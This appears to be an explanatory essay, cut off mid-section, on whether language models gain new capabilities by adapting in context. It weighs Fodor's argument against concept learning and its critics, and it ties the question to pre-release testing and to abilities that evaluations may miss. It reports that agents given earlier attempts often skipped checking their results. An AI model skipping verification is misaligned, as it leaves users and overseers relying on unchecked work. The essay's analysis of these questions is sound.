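# Does adapting inside the context window give a language model new capabilities, and does the answer matter for oversight?

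## What changes and what stays fixed when a model adapts in context

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers in the program, called weights, until its continuations resemble those in a very large body of writing. The weights determine how the model turns input into output, and they don't change in ordinary use. The model's behavior still varies a great deal with its input. A model that fails a task may succeed when its input also includes a few worked examples, a manual, or notes from its own earlier attempts. Researchers call this in-context learning. A more cautious name is in-context adaptation, which means a change in what a model does that comes from the text it is given, while its weights stay fixed.

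Researchers disagree about whether adapting in context gives a model a new ability or only brings out one that training had already put there. They also disagree about whether to call it learning. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which presents a programming language for people and models to share, takes the common view that, in use, "the model itself does not learn". By contrast, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a growing role for learning during use.

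The disagreement matters for oversight because developers' safety staff, government institutes and regulators usually test a model before its release. Users then give it contexts that no tester saw, such as a company's private code, a manual written last week or months of the model's own notes. If reading a context can only bring out abilities already in the weights, testers could in principle find those abilities before release, given good enough elicitation (prompting, tooling or further training meant to bring out a model's best performance). If reading can add abilities, tests without the later text may miss them, however carefully the testers prompt the model.

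### How the same weights give different output

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including instructions, examples, documents and whatever the model has written so far. Engineers measure its maximum size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a novel.

A model writes one token at a time. It first turns every token in the window into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists by multiplying them by the weights and mixing in information from other tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, written P(next token | *c*, θ), where *c* is the context and θ is all the weights. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

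Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a simple example. A prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends on "goodbye" and an arrow. A capable model continues with "au revoir". If Spanish words replace the French ones, the likely continuation becomes "adiós". The weights are the same in both runs, but the context and the intermediate numbers the model computes from it differ.

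We can split the context into some material *m*, such as the French examples, and a query *q*, such as "goodbye". The model computes a single function *f*(θ, *m*, *q*). When θ and *m* are fixed, this becomes a function of the query alone, *g*ₘ(*q*), which translates into French if the material is French examples and into Spanish if it is Spanish examples. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, but they disagree about whether the model had *g*ₘ all along, since θ settles what it would do with every possible *m*, or gained *g*ₘ on reading *m*, since it produces nothing of the kind without *m*. An older argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that no learner can gain a new concept by testing hypotheses, supports the first view.

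Translation from examples is only one of many kinds of in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues use the term for any case where a model uses earlier parts of a sequence to predict later parts better, provided it learned to do so by training on many different sequences. Their criterion compares two ideal predictors, one with the whole history and one with only the present item and its position. If the first makes smaller errors on average, then training on such sequences will produce some kind of in-context learning.

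Reproducing an item from memory after a delay already meets this criterion. So does working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it mean the suitcase. In more complex cases, models adapt to instructions, to explanations of worked answers, or to a prompt that casts them as an expert translator. Few people would say that a model gains an ability each time it resolves a pronoun, but many would say so of a model that picks up an unfamiliar language from a manual. Because the term "in-context learning" covers both cases, applying it to a model's behavior doesn't establish whether the model has gained a new capability.

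### Three ways of adapting after release

Text within a single session is the shortest-lived way for a model to adapt. When the session ends, the window empties and the model returns to its original state. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "largely static" after release and compares their state to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new lasting ones. Such a model can draw only on what training stored in its weights and the text currently in its window.

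Persistent memory gets around this by storing text. The model writes notes or files in one session and reads them in a later one. The harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its files, stores and fetches the text. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), for example, a coding agent repairs faulty programs, uses the feedback to revise a written "skill", and retrieves that skill when similar faults recur. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) kept a record of verdicts and corrections on its work. With Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed store, and the memory enabled it to solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Because the memory sits outside the model, people can inspect it, edit it and hand it to another agent, an advantage that *Decoupling Memory from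 Context* (2026) stresses. But as the store grows, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), the agent fetches more irrelevant notes, and lessons from one kind of task can harm its work on another.

The remaining way to adapt a model is to change its weights. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) describes a model that trains itself on the programming language Lua. The model writes programs based on sections of the Lua manual, and an interpreter runs them and records their output. The model then predicts each program's output four times. Programs that it mispredicts at least once go into a pool that the system uses to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. The new version replaces the old only if it passes a statistical test on other programs the system generated.

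"Continual learning" usually means lasting learning that happens after a model's release. The term covers both stored text and changed weights, so it does not specify where the change took place. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, think that the field confuses the two, and they propose removing the stored text to tell them apart. A person who has absorbed a lesson no longer needs the diary they wrote it in. By this check, an agent with a growing archive and fixed weights has become a better system, but without the archive it is only as competent as it was on the first day.

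An experiment with FORM, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic calculations, shows the check at work on one small model. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, asked the model Qwen3-8B for a hundred FORM programs. None ran. With the opening 6,000 characters of a syntax guide placed before each request, 34 ran. Chargeishvili then trained the model on 4,633 checked examples, and 83 programs ran with no guide at all. Take away the guide and the original model falls back to zero, while the retrained one stays at 83. (Running is a low bar. Of the retrained model's programs that he could check against a reference answer, 18% matched it, though many of the instructions left the intended answer open.)

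Retraining does not always work better than adapting in context, however. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a nine-billion-weight model streams of related tasks in a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored it on each task before it could adapt to that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. With no adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Putting records of its earlier attempts back into the context raised this to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Both methods have drawbacks. The records take up limited room in the context window and require computation at every use, while weight updates take a lot of computation and can damage performance on other tasks.

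### A model reads the manual of an invented language

In a hypothetical example, someone invents a programming language and writes a manual for it but publishes neither. A model with fixed weights cannot write a requested program in this language, because nothing in its training described the syntax. When the manual is added to the context window, the model writes programs that run and do what was asked. In a new session without the manual, it fails again. Did the model have a new capability during the session with the manual?

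*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests cases close to this one. Experts wrote 500 contexts full of new or very obscure material, including programming languages with their own syntax, the laws of fictional countries and altered scientific definitions. Without the contexts, the one model tested this way solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The contexts clearly helped, but the models still failed most of the tasks with the material in the window.

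In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Cangjie, a real programming language that first appeared in June 2024 and had little public code. The models could browse and search the official documentation, run code and try solutions against public tests, with up to fifteen turns per problem. On 155 programming problems, accuracy rose from 3% to 63% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 8% to 74% for Qwen3-Max and from 45% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

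These results are less clear-cut than the invented example in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already solve almost half the problems unaided, so the documentation improved a skill it partly had. Second, reading accounted for only part of the improvement. When Shen and colleagues removed the tools for running and testing code, Qwen3-Max dropped from 74% to 54%. A model that tries a construction, gets an error message and corrects itself is also adapting to text in its context, but that text comes from experiment rather than from the manual.

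A language can also be new in its notation but ordinary in its ideas. Chargeishvili found that large models with no guide wrote no valid programs for requests that depended on FORM's peculiar idioms, yet three of them solved between seven and nine of 22 self-contained problems that looked more like general symbolic programming. A model may well have learned much of what it needs for an invented language (loops, variables, functions) from other languages, in which case the manual supplies only new names and rules for combining them. A large part of the dispute is about how much the model still has to learn from the manual.

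### Three versions of the question

"Can the model do it?" has at least three meanings, and the answers can differ.

One meaning of "capability" is expressive power, or what the system could ever compute given unlimited memory and time and any context. Reading the manual can't change this. If some context would lead the model to write correct programs in the invented language, that was true before the model read the manual, because the manual is one of the possible contexts. Someone who uses "capability" only in this sense will conclude that in-context adaptation never adds one.

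**Can it do so within its limits of memory and time?** The answer to this question can be very different from the answer to the previous one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems in each of five deliberately awkward programming languages. Brainfuck has just eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and alter them. Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. All five are Turing-complete, meaning that with enough memory they can express any computation that Python can, so every problem had a solution. With the documentation in its prompt and a single attempt, GPT-5.4 solved two of the Brainfuck problems and none in Whitespace. Even with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, it solved no more than 11% of the problems in any of the languages.

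Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then tested the same model on four of these languages in a workspace where it could save files and run code any number of times. It solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and all 80 in Whitespace. For Brainfuck, it mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing the code directly. When the researchers forbade this, its score fell to 29. The same workspace did not help Kimi K2.5, which could not make good use of it and averaged 11% across the four languages.

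**Will a model do a task reliably from an ordinary starting context?** An ordinary context is what a user would supply, such as a request and some documentation, without material that an expert has prepared to get the best result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems from the standard prompt. Sharma and colleagues added written advice distilled from a stronger model's sessions, and it still solved 12. They then supplied a small library of working Python helpers, with no solved problems in it, and the score rose to 64. Sonnet could therefore solve most of the problems with a context of manageable size, but it rarely solved them from the ordinary one. A fair objection is that the library supplied part of the skill.

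Testers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when it is well prompted and trying, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Text in the context can shift either, and a poor result from an ordinary context can reflect either. Mirtaheri and colleagues found from their agents' records that those with earlier attempts in the context looked things up less and finished sooner, which fits with their having learned how the environment worked. The same agents also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their results. Their weights had not changed, and nothing suggests that they had lost the ability to check. They had become less inclined to, and a test that recorded only the final score would not have distinguished this from a lack of skill.

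## Fodor's argument that new concepts cannot be learned

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued from 1975 onward that nobody can learn a genuinely new concept. He was writing about people, but his reasoning concerns any learner that starts with a fixed stock of materials and chooses among the things it can build from them. It therefore also bears on a language model whose weights stay fixed while it processes text.

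For Fodor, a concept is a mental representation that stands for a property and that a thinker can combine with other concepts to form thoughts. Someone with the concept COW can think that this animal is a cow or that no cow is blue. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) Fodor held that people think in an inner "language of thought" whose words are concepts. Some concepts are built from others, as PURPLE ACCORDION is built from PURPLE and ACCORDION. A concept is primitive if it isn't built from other concepts in the same mind.

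Adults seem to have far more concepts than infants, and most people assume that adults learned the extra ones. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which contestants jump onto a pivoting pole and try to vault as far as possible across a canal. A reader who had never heard of the sport now has at least a rough concept of it. Fodor would agree that something happened to this reader but deny that the reader learned a new concept.

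### The argument in premises

Psychologists have often studied concept learning with a guessing game. An experimenter shows a series of shapes that vary in color, form and size, and the learner guesses whether each one is a "dax". The experimenter corrects the wrong guesses until the learner makes no more mistakes. Suppose that the daxes are the shapes that are green or triangular. Fodor's argument about such a learner runs as follows:

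1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about which things it applies to and to test them against experience.
2. To test the correct hypothesis, that daxes are the things that are green or triangular, the learner must think of things as green or triangular.
3. Anyone who can think of things as green or triangular already has the concept that "dax" expresses.
4. So the learner had the concept before finishing the process that was supposed to teach it.

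The learner did find out which concept the experimenter had in mind. Fodor called this belief fixation. Evidence changes how strongly the learner believes each hypothesis, but the hypotheses must be available beforehand.

Suppose a learner has only two primitive concepts, GREEN and TRIANGULAR, and can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. This learner can distinguish four sorts of thing: green triangles, other green things, other triangles, and everything else. A concept may include or exclude each sort, so there are 2⁴ = 16 concepts that differ in what they apply to, counting the ones that apply to everything and to nothing. These sixteen are the compositional closure of the learner's primitives, meaning everything the learner can build from them. Examples of daxes raise the learner's confidence in some of the sixteen and lower it in others, but no number of examples will add a seventeenth.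 If the daxes are the large shapes, this learner will never work that out. A third primitive, LARGE, would expand the closure to 2⁸ = 256 concepts, but the learner cannot get LARGE by testing hypotheses, because none of the available hypotheses involves size.

The argument depends heavily on its opening premise. Fodor defended it by comparing learning with other ways of acquiring a concept, such as surgery, a pill or a blow to the head. Nobody would call those learning, because they provide no evidence. If people learn COW from cows, then seeing cows must give them evidence of what COW applies to, and Fodor knew of only one process that uses such evidence, inference to a hypothesis. He also pointed to pairs of concepts that apply to exactly the same things. In a textbook example, every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but thinking of an animal as having a heart is different from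 thinking of it as having kidneys. Fodor thought that if two people see the same animals and acquire different concepts, they must have generalized under different hypotheses.

### Three versions, from 1975 to 2008

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor was mainly concerned with the expressive power of this inner code. Suppose a learner arrives at a concept by testing hypotheses. If the concept is a combination of concepts the learner already had, the inner code could already express it. If it is primitive, no combination of the learner's other concepts expresses it, so the learner cannot state the hypothesis that needs testing. Either way, learning adds nothing to what the code can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no program enables the language to express something it could not express before.

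Fodor did not think this part of his case was original. At a symposium transcribed as *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he said that empiricist philosophers since Locke had taken for granted that primitive concepts are unlearned. He also allowed that a mind can change in other ways, such as when a child's memory grows. The 1975 book left it unclear whether a new combination of old concepts counts as learned.

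Fodor took up that question in a 1981 essay, "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy". A combination of concepts might exist at first only as a hypothesis, unavailable to memory, perception and ordinary reasoning. Once the evidence supports it, the rest of the mind can use it. Fodor was willing to call this learning, since the person gains the use of a concept through a rational process.

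He then argued that it rarely happens, because hardly any concepts that correspond to single words are combinations. BACHELOR may be UNMARRIED MAN, and mathematicians designed PRIME NUMBER to have a definition, but attempts to define ordinary words usually fail. For example, "lift" does not mean "cause to go up", because a person who startles a bird into the air causes it to go up without lifting it. Fodor reasoned that if most word-sized concepts have no definitions, they are primitive and therefore unlearned, CARBURETOR as much as RED. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis use the title as the name for this view that virtually all word-sized concepts are innate. Fodor ended his essay by telling readers "I am not convinced myself".

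In the 1981 account, an innate concept is one that the organism's biology has already made possible and that experience triggers, so it need not be present and in use at birth. Triggering differs from learning in that the cause may have little to do with the concept and the process doesn't use evidence. If a flash of light reliably gave infants the concept TIGER, that would be triggering. Piattelli-Palmarini (2017), in *Fodor and the innateness of all basic concepts*, defends this account over the idea that learners construct their concepts by trial and error. Many philosophers find the account hard to believe for concepts such as X-RAY, which people acquire only after much teaching, or even for TIGER, which they tend to get from tigers, pictures of tigers and talk about tigers.

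The last and most extreme version is in *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008). Fodor decided that he need not have argued about definitions, because "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". He argued that nobody can learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, which is obviously a combination, because a learner who tests the hypothesis that daxes are green or triangular is already thinking of things as green or triangular. He had made the same point about BACHELOR at the 2005 symposium. A person who can think about unmarried men already has the concept, whether or not it has a definition.

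This version relies on a particular view of what it takes to have a concept. Most psychologists treat having a concept as a skill, typically the skill of sorting things that fall under the concept from things that don't. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, rejected this and held that to have a concept is to be able to think about things "as such", so to have COW is to be able to think of cows as cows. In his view, people sort cows by thinking about which things are cows, and they can think about many things they cannot sort.

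In 2008, Fodor proposed that people acquire concepts in two stages, rather than concluding that all concepts are innate. First they learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what, say, doorknobs are usually like. Then a process in the brain turns the stereotype into the concept DOORKNOB. This process is "a kind of thing that our sort of brain just does". It involves no reasoning and uses no evidence, so people acquire the concept without learning it.

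Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, found a serious problem with this proposal. If all learning is hypothesis testing, learning a stereotype requires a hypothesis about that stereotype, so the person must already have had the stereotype. If people can learn stereotypes some other way, perhaps they can learn concepts that way too. Fodor cannot easily reply that a stereotype is just a combination of familiar features, since his 2008 argument also rules out learning combinations.

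Margolis and Laurence also challenge the claim that concepts made by combining others cannot be learned. They imagine a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with a sequence of eight moves. She watches her classmates and tries to represent the sequence, gets it wrong, watches again and makes corrections. When she notices the last move she was missing, she is confident of the whole sequence before she has ever put it together in her mind. She gathered the evidence before she formed the finished concept, so she did not need to have the concept already in order to test it.

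Fodor could respond that the dancer was able to think of this sequence from the start, because she had a concept of each move and of one move following another. But eight different moves can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and she had thought of only a few of them. In 1981 Fodor distinguished between a combination a person could form and one ready for use in thought. Given that distinction, the dancer has learned something that deserves to count as a concept. She has not gained expressive power, though, so the 1975 conclusion is unaffected.

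### Learning without testing hypotheses

Most critics have tried to show that people can learn new primitives, since only these would increase expressive power. One way is to deny that learning always involves hypotheses. People who memorize a phone number don't guess at it and then check the guess. According to Margolis and Laurence, people can acquire concepts in a similar way. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time immediately forms the concept BLACK SWAN. A student acquires the concept of a valid argument by hearing a logic teacher define it. Neither person chooses between rival hypotheses.

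But BLACK SWAN combines other concepts, so Margolis and Laurence also need an example of a primitive concept. They use ZEBRA and borrow Fodor's own theory of what makes it a concept of zebras. According to that theory, zebras reliably cause people to use ZEBRA. Horses sometimes do too, when people mistake them for zebras, but only because the link with zebras exists. To acquire the concept, a person needs some mental mechanism that sets up and maintains this link.

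A child who meets a zebra records its stripes, shape and way of moving, and associates them with a new mental label. Children also tend to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that explains how they look. A child who hears that a striped animal is really a painted horse will therefore stop applying the label to it. The label comes to apply to zebras rather than to anything with stripes, even though the child has never formed or tested a definition of a zebra.

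In *LOT 2*, Fodor objected that the child in this story learns a small theory about zebras and acquires the concept along with it, without learning the concept. Ancient Greeks who took the stars to be holes in the heavens could still think about stars. Fodor argued that since a false and badly supported theory can connect a person to stars, the connection need not be learned. Someone might even get the theory from being dropped on the head. Margolis and Laurence reply that such flukes don't show that learning never occurs, just as penguins don't show that birds can't fly. Normally, the child takes in relevant information about zebras, using faculties whose function is to do that.

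Fodor also asked for a definition of learning that would cover their examples. They decline to give one, pointing out that he spent much of his career arguing that almost nothing has a definition. Instead, they suggest that learning typically responds to the environment, uses mental systems whose function is to respond that way, and connects the content of the experience with the content of what the person learns. The zebra case has all of these features, unlike acquiring a concept from a pill or a blow to the head.

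Sterelny had earlier reached a similar position in *Fodor's nativism*. He agreed with Fodor that people don't generally acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but denied that most concepts are triggered, because the mind processes the relevant experience and the experience isn't arbitrary. This position seems right, and it is enough to refute the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. However, a defender of Fodor could concede that the process counts as learning and still make a narrower claim. The child was already equipped to make a label for whatever animal came along. Seeing a zebra determines which label the child makes, but it may not change the range of labels the child could make.

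### A new symbol for something known only by description

Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, describes how a new primitive might arise. A small child watches her father shave every morning. She can think about razors only indirectly, as "the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face". She judges that this kind of thing exists and is worth keeping track of. She then introduces a new mental symbol, RAZOR, for whatever that kind is, a step Weiskopf calls coining. Detectives do something similar in public language when they name an unknown killer Jack the Ripper.

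One could object that the child has only repackaged a description she could already think. Weiskopf responds that the description only fixes what the symbol refers to. If her father grows a beard, nothing will fit the description, but RAZOR will still refer to razors. Being a razor and being the thing her father uses are different properties, even if the same objects happen to have both. So the child can now think about a property she couldn't directly represent before, which Weiskopf counts as an increase in expressive power.

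The account also explains why coining is unlike triggering. Seeing a razor isn't enough to make a child coin a symbol, since the child also has to judge that the razor belongs to a kind worth naming. Weiskopf cites experiments by the psychologist Sandra Waxman and colleagues in which preschool children sorting pictures easily grouped dogs with dogs and fish with fish, but had trouble grouping different animals together as animals. They did better when the experimenter gave the group an unfamiliar noun. Weiskopf suggests that a child who hears several dissimilar things called "blickets" infers that they have something important in common, coins a symbol for it, and then starts looking for what they share.

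A defender of Fodor can also object that having the concept of a razor means thinking about razors as razors. On the first morning, the child may be thinking only about whatever her father uses, in which case her new symbol is an abbreviation and not yet a new concept. Weiskopf needs her to have the new concept as soon as she coins the symbol. He supports this with a plausible theory of how names refer, but a follower of Fodor does not have to extend that theory to thought.

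Weiskopf also accepts that coining has a limit. Coining adds new symbols of types that the mind can already handle, much as a speaker adds a noun to a language that already has nouns. It doesn't change the rules for combining or interpreting symbols, so a mind that had no way to use anything like an adverb could not coin one.

### How children learn to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the idea that the mind's rules and starting materials determine everything in advance. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she describes children's conceptual development as a series of qualitative changes, with number as her main example.

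According to Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, infants and toddlers have three systems that carry some information about number, but none can represent exactly seven. One tracks individual objects, but only about three at a time. Another estimates quantities and can tell 10 from 20 but not 10 from 11. The third comes with language, through distinctions such as "a" versus "some".

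American middle-class children learn to recite the number words soon after they turn two. At first the list means no more to them than the alphabet. They then work out that "one" means one, and treat the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". At this stage a child can recite the list well past four but cannot hand over five toys when asked.

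Carey explains the next step by what she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The child notices that when she counts three things, the last word she says is also her word for a set of that size. This leads her to match the order of the words in the list with the order of sets that grow by one thing at a time. She concludes that moving to the next word means adding one more thing. "Seven" now means exactly seven to her, though she had no way to represent seven before. The words in the list were placeholders that acquired their meaning from their position in it.

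Carey supports her account with an experiment that she and Irene Pepperberg conducted on Alex, a grey parrot that Pepperberg had trained for decades. Alex could label sets of one to six objects, though he had learned the words out of order and nobody had taught him to count. Over about a year, Pepperberg taught him names for the written numerals 7 and 8 without ever pairing them with sets of objects. She then taught him that 7 is bigger than 6 and that 8 is bigger than 7. When first asked how many objects were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. With a set of eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. In a further test, he picked out the set of the named size in 11 of 12 trials. Carey argues that he could not have confirmed a hypothesis about these words, because he had received no feedback on using them to label sets. However, she and Pepperberg did not know how finely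 Alex could tell quantities apart without words, so the result does not show what he could already represent before the training.

Fodor's defenders have a strong response to the counting example, which is that whole numbers can be defined using simpler ideas, such as one and "the next after". In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model that learned the meanings of "one" to "ten" by combining fifteen primitive operations. It tried more than 11,000 hypotheses and went through stages much like the ones children go through. If children have similar primitives, they could have built the concept SEVEN from them all along.

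Carey thinks real children don't learn this way. The model started with powerful logical tools that nobody has shown toddlers to have, and its designers gave it only primitives that bear on number. With a child's full range of concepts, the search would become unmanageable. But if children's innate logic turned out to be sufficient to express arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases expressive power. She would still claim to have described how children become able to count.

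### Having a concept and being able to use it

The philosopher Georges Rey thinks Carey has described only this last process. Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, doubts that any evidence about which concepts children show in their thinking can settle what their minds have the power to express. He calls a concept manifest if a person can currently use it in thought, and possessed if it could become manifest. Bootstrapping may make SEVEN manifest, but the child must understand the analogy between the list and the growing sets, and Rey argues that this already takes the expressive power Carey is trying to explain. The same objection applies to the child with the razor and the child with the zebra.

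Carey replies that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", because nobody has ever denied that the concepts people end up using were possible outcomes of their development. On this definition, even the firmest opponent of innate ideas would have to agree that newborns possess DEMOCRACY and QUARK. Rule and Piantadosi also find Rey's notion of innateness vacuous.

Carey's best illustration is the indigo bunting, which migrates at night and finds north by the stars. Nestlings watch the sky, and their brains pick out the point it turns around. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later navigated by that point. A bunting can therefore learn any of an enormous number of star patterns, and Rey would have to say that it possesses a representation of north for each one. But nothing in the nestling's brain describes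 those patterns, and the bird never compares them; a mechanism simply responds to whatever sky the bird sees. Carey argues that it is therefore misleading to call the possible results a space of hypotheses that were already there. Rule and Piantadosi doubt that this is concept learning at all, since the bird may have had a concept of north from the start and only needed to find out where to look. Their objection weakens the bunting as an example of a new concept, but it doesn't affect Carey's point that a possible result of learning need not be a hypothesis the learner already had.

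Much of the dispute is about words. Both sides agree that a two-year-old cannot think about exactly seven things and that a five-year-old can. They also agree that a child's initial makeup and possible experiences together determine which concepts the child could end up with. Rey says the child "possesses" every concept in that set. Carey thinks that is a bad word for it, and no experiment could decide who is right.

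Their factual disagreement is about whether the concepts and logical tools that a young child can actually use are enough to define the later concept. If they are, the child progresses by searching through combinations of these primitives, and someone who knew them could in principle write down SEVEN before the child thought of it. If they aren't, a list of the primitives would include neither the later concept nor a way to construct it, and an observer would have to study how the child learns and from what. Carey admits that psychologists don't yet know enough about children's early logic to say which is right.

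### What follows for the manual of an invented language

Suppose the unpublished manual of an invented programming language defines a command, `tarn`, that goes through a list of numbers from last to first and stops at the first negative one it reaches. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that a language model has concepts. A capable model could have written this procedure in Python before it saw the manual, so on the 1975 version of the argument, `tarn` adds nothing to what the model can express. On the 1981 version, the model may still have learned something, because it had not combined these pieces under a name before and can now use the combination. On the 2008 version, it learned no concept.

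Programming languages suit Fodor's argument well. Ordinary words are hard to define, but people design commands to have exact definitions, so a manual consists largely of instructions for combining familiar ideas. The replies to Fodor apply better to what the manual leaves out. Suppose a program fails with an unexplained error. The model writes in its notes that it must avoid "the E41 condition", uses that label while it experiments, and only later finds out what the condition is. This resembles Weiskopf's coining, and it may be common in practice, given how much Qwen3-Max depended on running code when Shen and colleagues tested it on Cangjie.

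Fodor's argument is in one respect stronger for a model with fixed weights than for a child. A child's brain changes physically throughout childhood, and Fodor always allowed that such changes might produce concepts by some route other than learning. A model adapting in context has no such route, because the equivalent change would be retraining, which in-context adaptation excludes by definition.

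Fixed weights also give Rey's notion of possession a precise meaning, which is that a model possesses every function *g*ₘ it would compute for some possible text *m*. But this precision doesn't make the notion more useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, about 10⁶⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different texts fill the window. Carey's complaint therefore applies here too, because we learn almost nothing about whether a user will ever bring out a function from knowing that the model possesses it.

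The argument also applies to training, as Rule and Piantadosi point out. A neural network's design determines in advance which values its weights can take, and training only selects among them. By this reasoning, an untrained network already has every ability that training could give it. Someone who uses Fodor's argument to show that reading adds nothing to a model would have to say the same about training, and hardly anyone who builds or tests models would accept that. Fodor's argument gives no reason to treat the two differently, though there may be other good reasons, such as that the effects of training last.

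A different reason the argument does not carry over to most capabilities is that a skill is not a concept. Fodor himself insisted on this when he denied that having a concept amounts to being able to sort things. His conclusion is about what a learner can think, whereas testers usually want to know what a model can do. Weiskopf notes that people learn many skills without confirming any proposition. For instance, a complicated shape begins to stand out from its background with practice, and the learner may have done no more than store images or shift attention.

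A model can have the concepts that a task requires and still fail at it, as seems to have happened when Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Brainfuck, a programming language with eight commands. Each command is easy to define in terms that any programmer knows, so a lack of concepts is unlikely to explain why Sonnet failed most of the problems when given the standard prompt. A library of helper programs raised its score, and Fodor could say that the library helped Sonnet make better use of concepts it already had. That may be true, but a tester couldn't use it to predict the score. Fodor's argument fits written advice best, since a model can understand advice only if it has the concepts the advice uses. But the written advice that Sonnet received did not raise its score.

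## The connectionist reply: learning as the building of representations

Connectionism is an approach to psychology that models the mind as a network of simple connected units instead of a store of sentences in an inner language. Connectionists reject Fodor's premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. In their account, learning adjusts the strengths of many connections, called weights, until new internal representations form, without the learner ever stating or checking a hypothesis. This reply should suit today's language models, which descend from the networks that connectionists studied in the 1980s, but it explains learning by changes in the weights, and these stay fixed when a model adapts in context.

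### How a network forms categories that nobody gave it

Each unit in a network holds a number called its activation. The program computes this number by multiplying each incoming unit's activation by the weight on its connection, adding up the results and applying a simple function, such as a threshold. Hidden units lie between the input and output units, and the designer doesn't specify their activations. In training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

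In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used this method to train NETtalk, a network that converted English text into speech sounds. Its weights were random at first, and the activation patterns of its hidden units formed no relevant groups. After training, the patterns fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used this division to help choose the right sound.

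In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses NETtalk as a counterexample to Fodor. Even before training, some patterns in the hidden units were more likely when the input was a vowel. Shea calls this correlational information, which is also what wet pavement carries about recent rain. Such information is everywhere, and philosophers agree that it isn't enough for representation. Training used these correlations to build representations of vowels. Since the hidden units represented nothing at the start, they could not have expressed a hypothesis about vowels. Yet the process was learning rather than triggering, because the network extracted the categories from its examples.

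Philosophers disagree about what makes a pattern a representation. Shea tries two theories on NETtalk. One is Fodor's own, which Margolis and Laurence applied to ZEBRA. The other is based on use, so a pattern represents vowels if it correlates with vowels and the rest of the system relies on that correlation to produce the right output. On either theory, NETtalk's hidden layer had no representation of vowels before training and had one afterward.

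Fodor's argument against this sort of claim starts from the connectionist view that representations are "distributed", or spread over many units. He asked what they are spread over. If the answer is neurons, connectionism only describes how brains implement a psychology that some other theory must supply. If the answer is other representations, connectionists are building complex concepts from simpler ones, as philosophers have done for centuries.

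He and Ernest Lepore raised the second point against Paul Churchland, a philosopher who treated a network's possible activation patterns as points in a space, with similar things close together. They took each hidden unit in Churchland's account to stand for some small feature, which would make every concept a weighted combination of features. Shea replies that a unit need not stand for anything. A color-classifying network by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell took in twelve light readings as eight-digit binary numbers, with one input unit for each of the 96 digits. A single digit means nothing without the other seven in its number. So a representation can be spread over units that carry information without representing anything themselves.

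### New dimensions for sorting things

Clatterbuck and Gentry develop the idea of a space of concepts further in *Learning incommensurate concepts*. They treat things as points in a space whose dimensions are features such as height and weight. Some concepts are regions of this space, such as the tall and heavy corner where giraffes fall, and others are the dimensions themselves.

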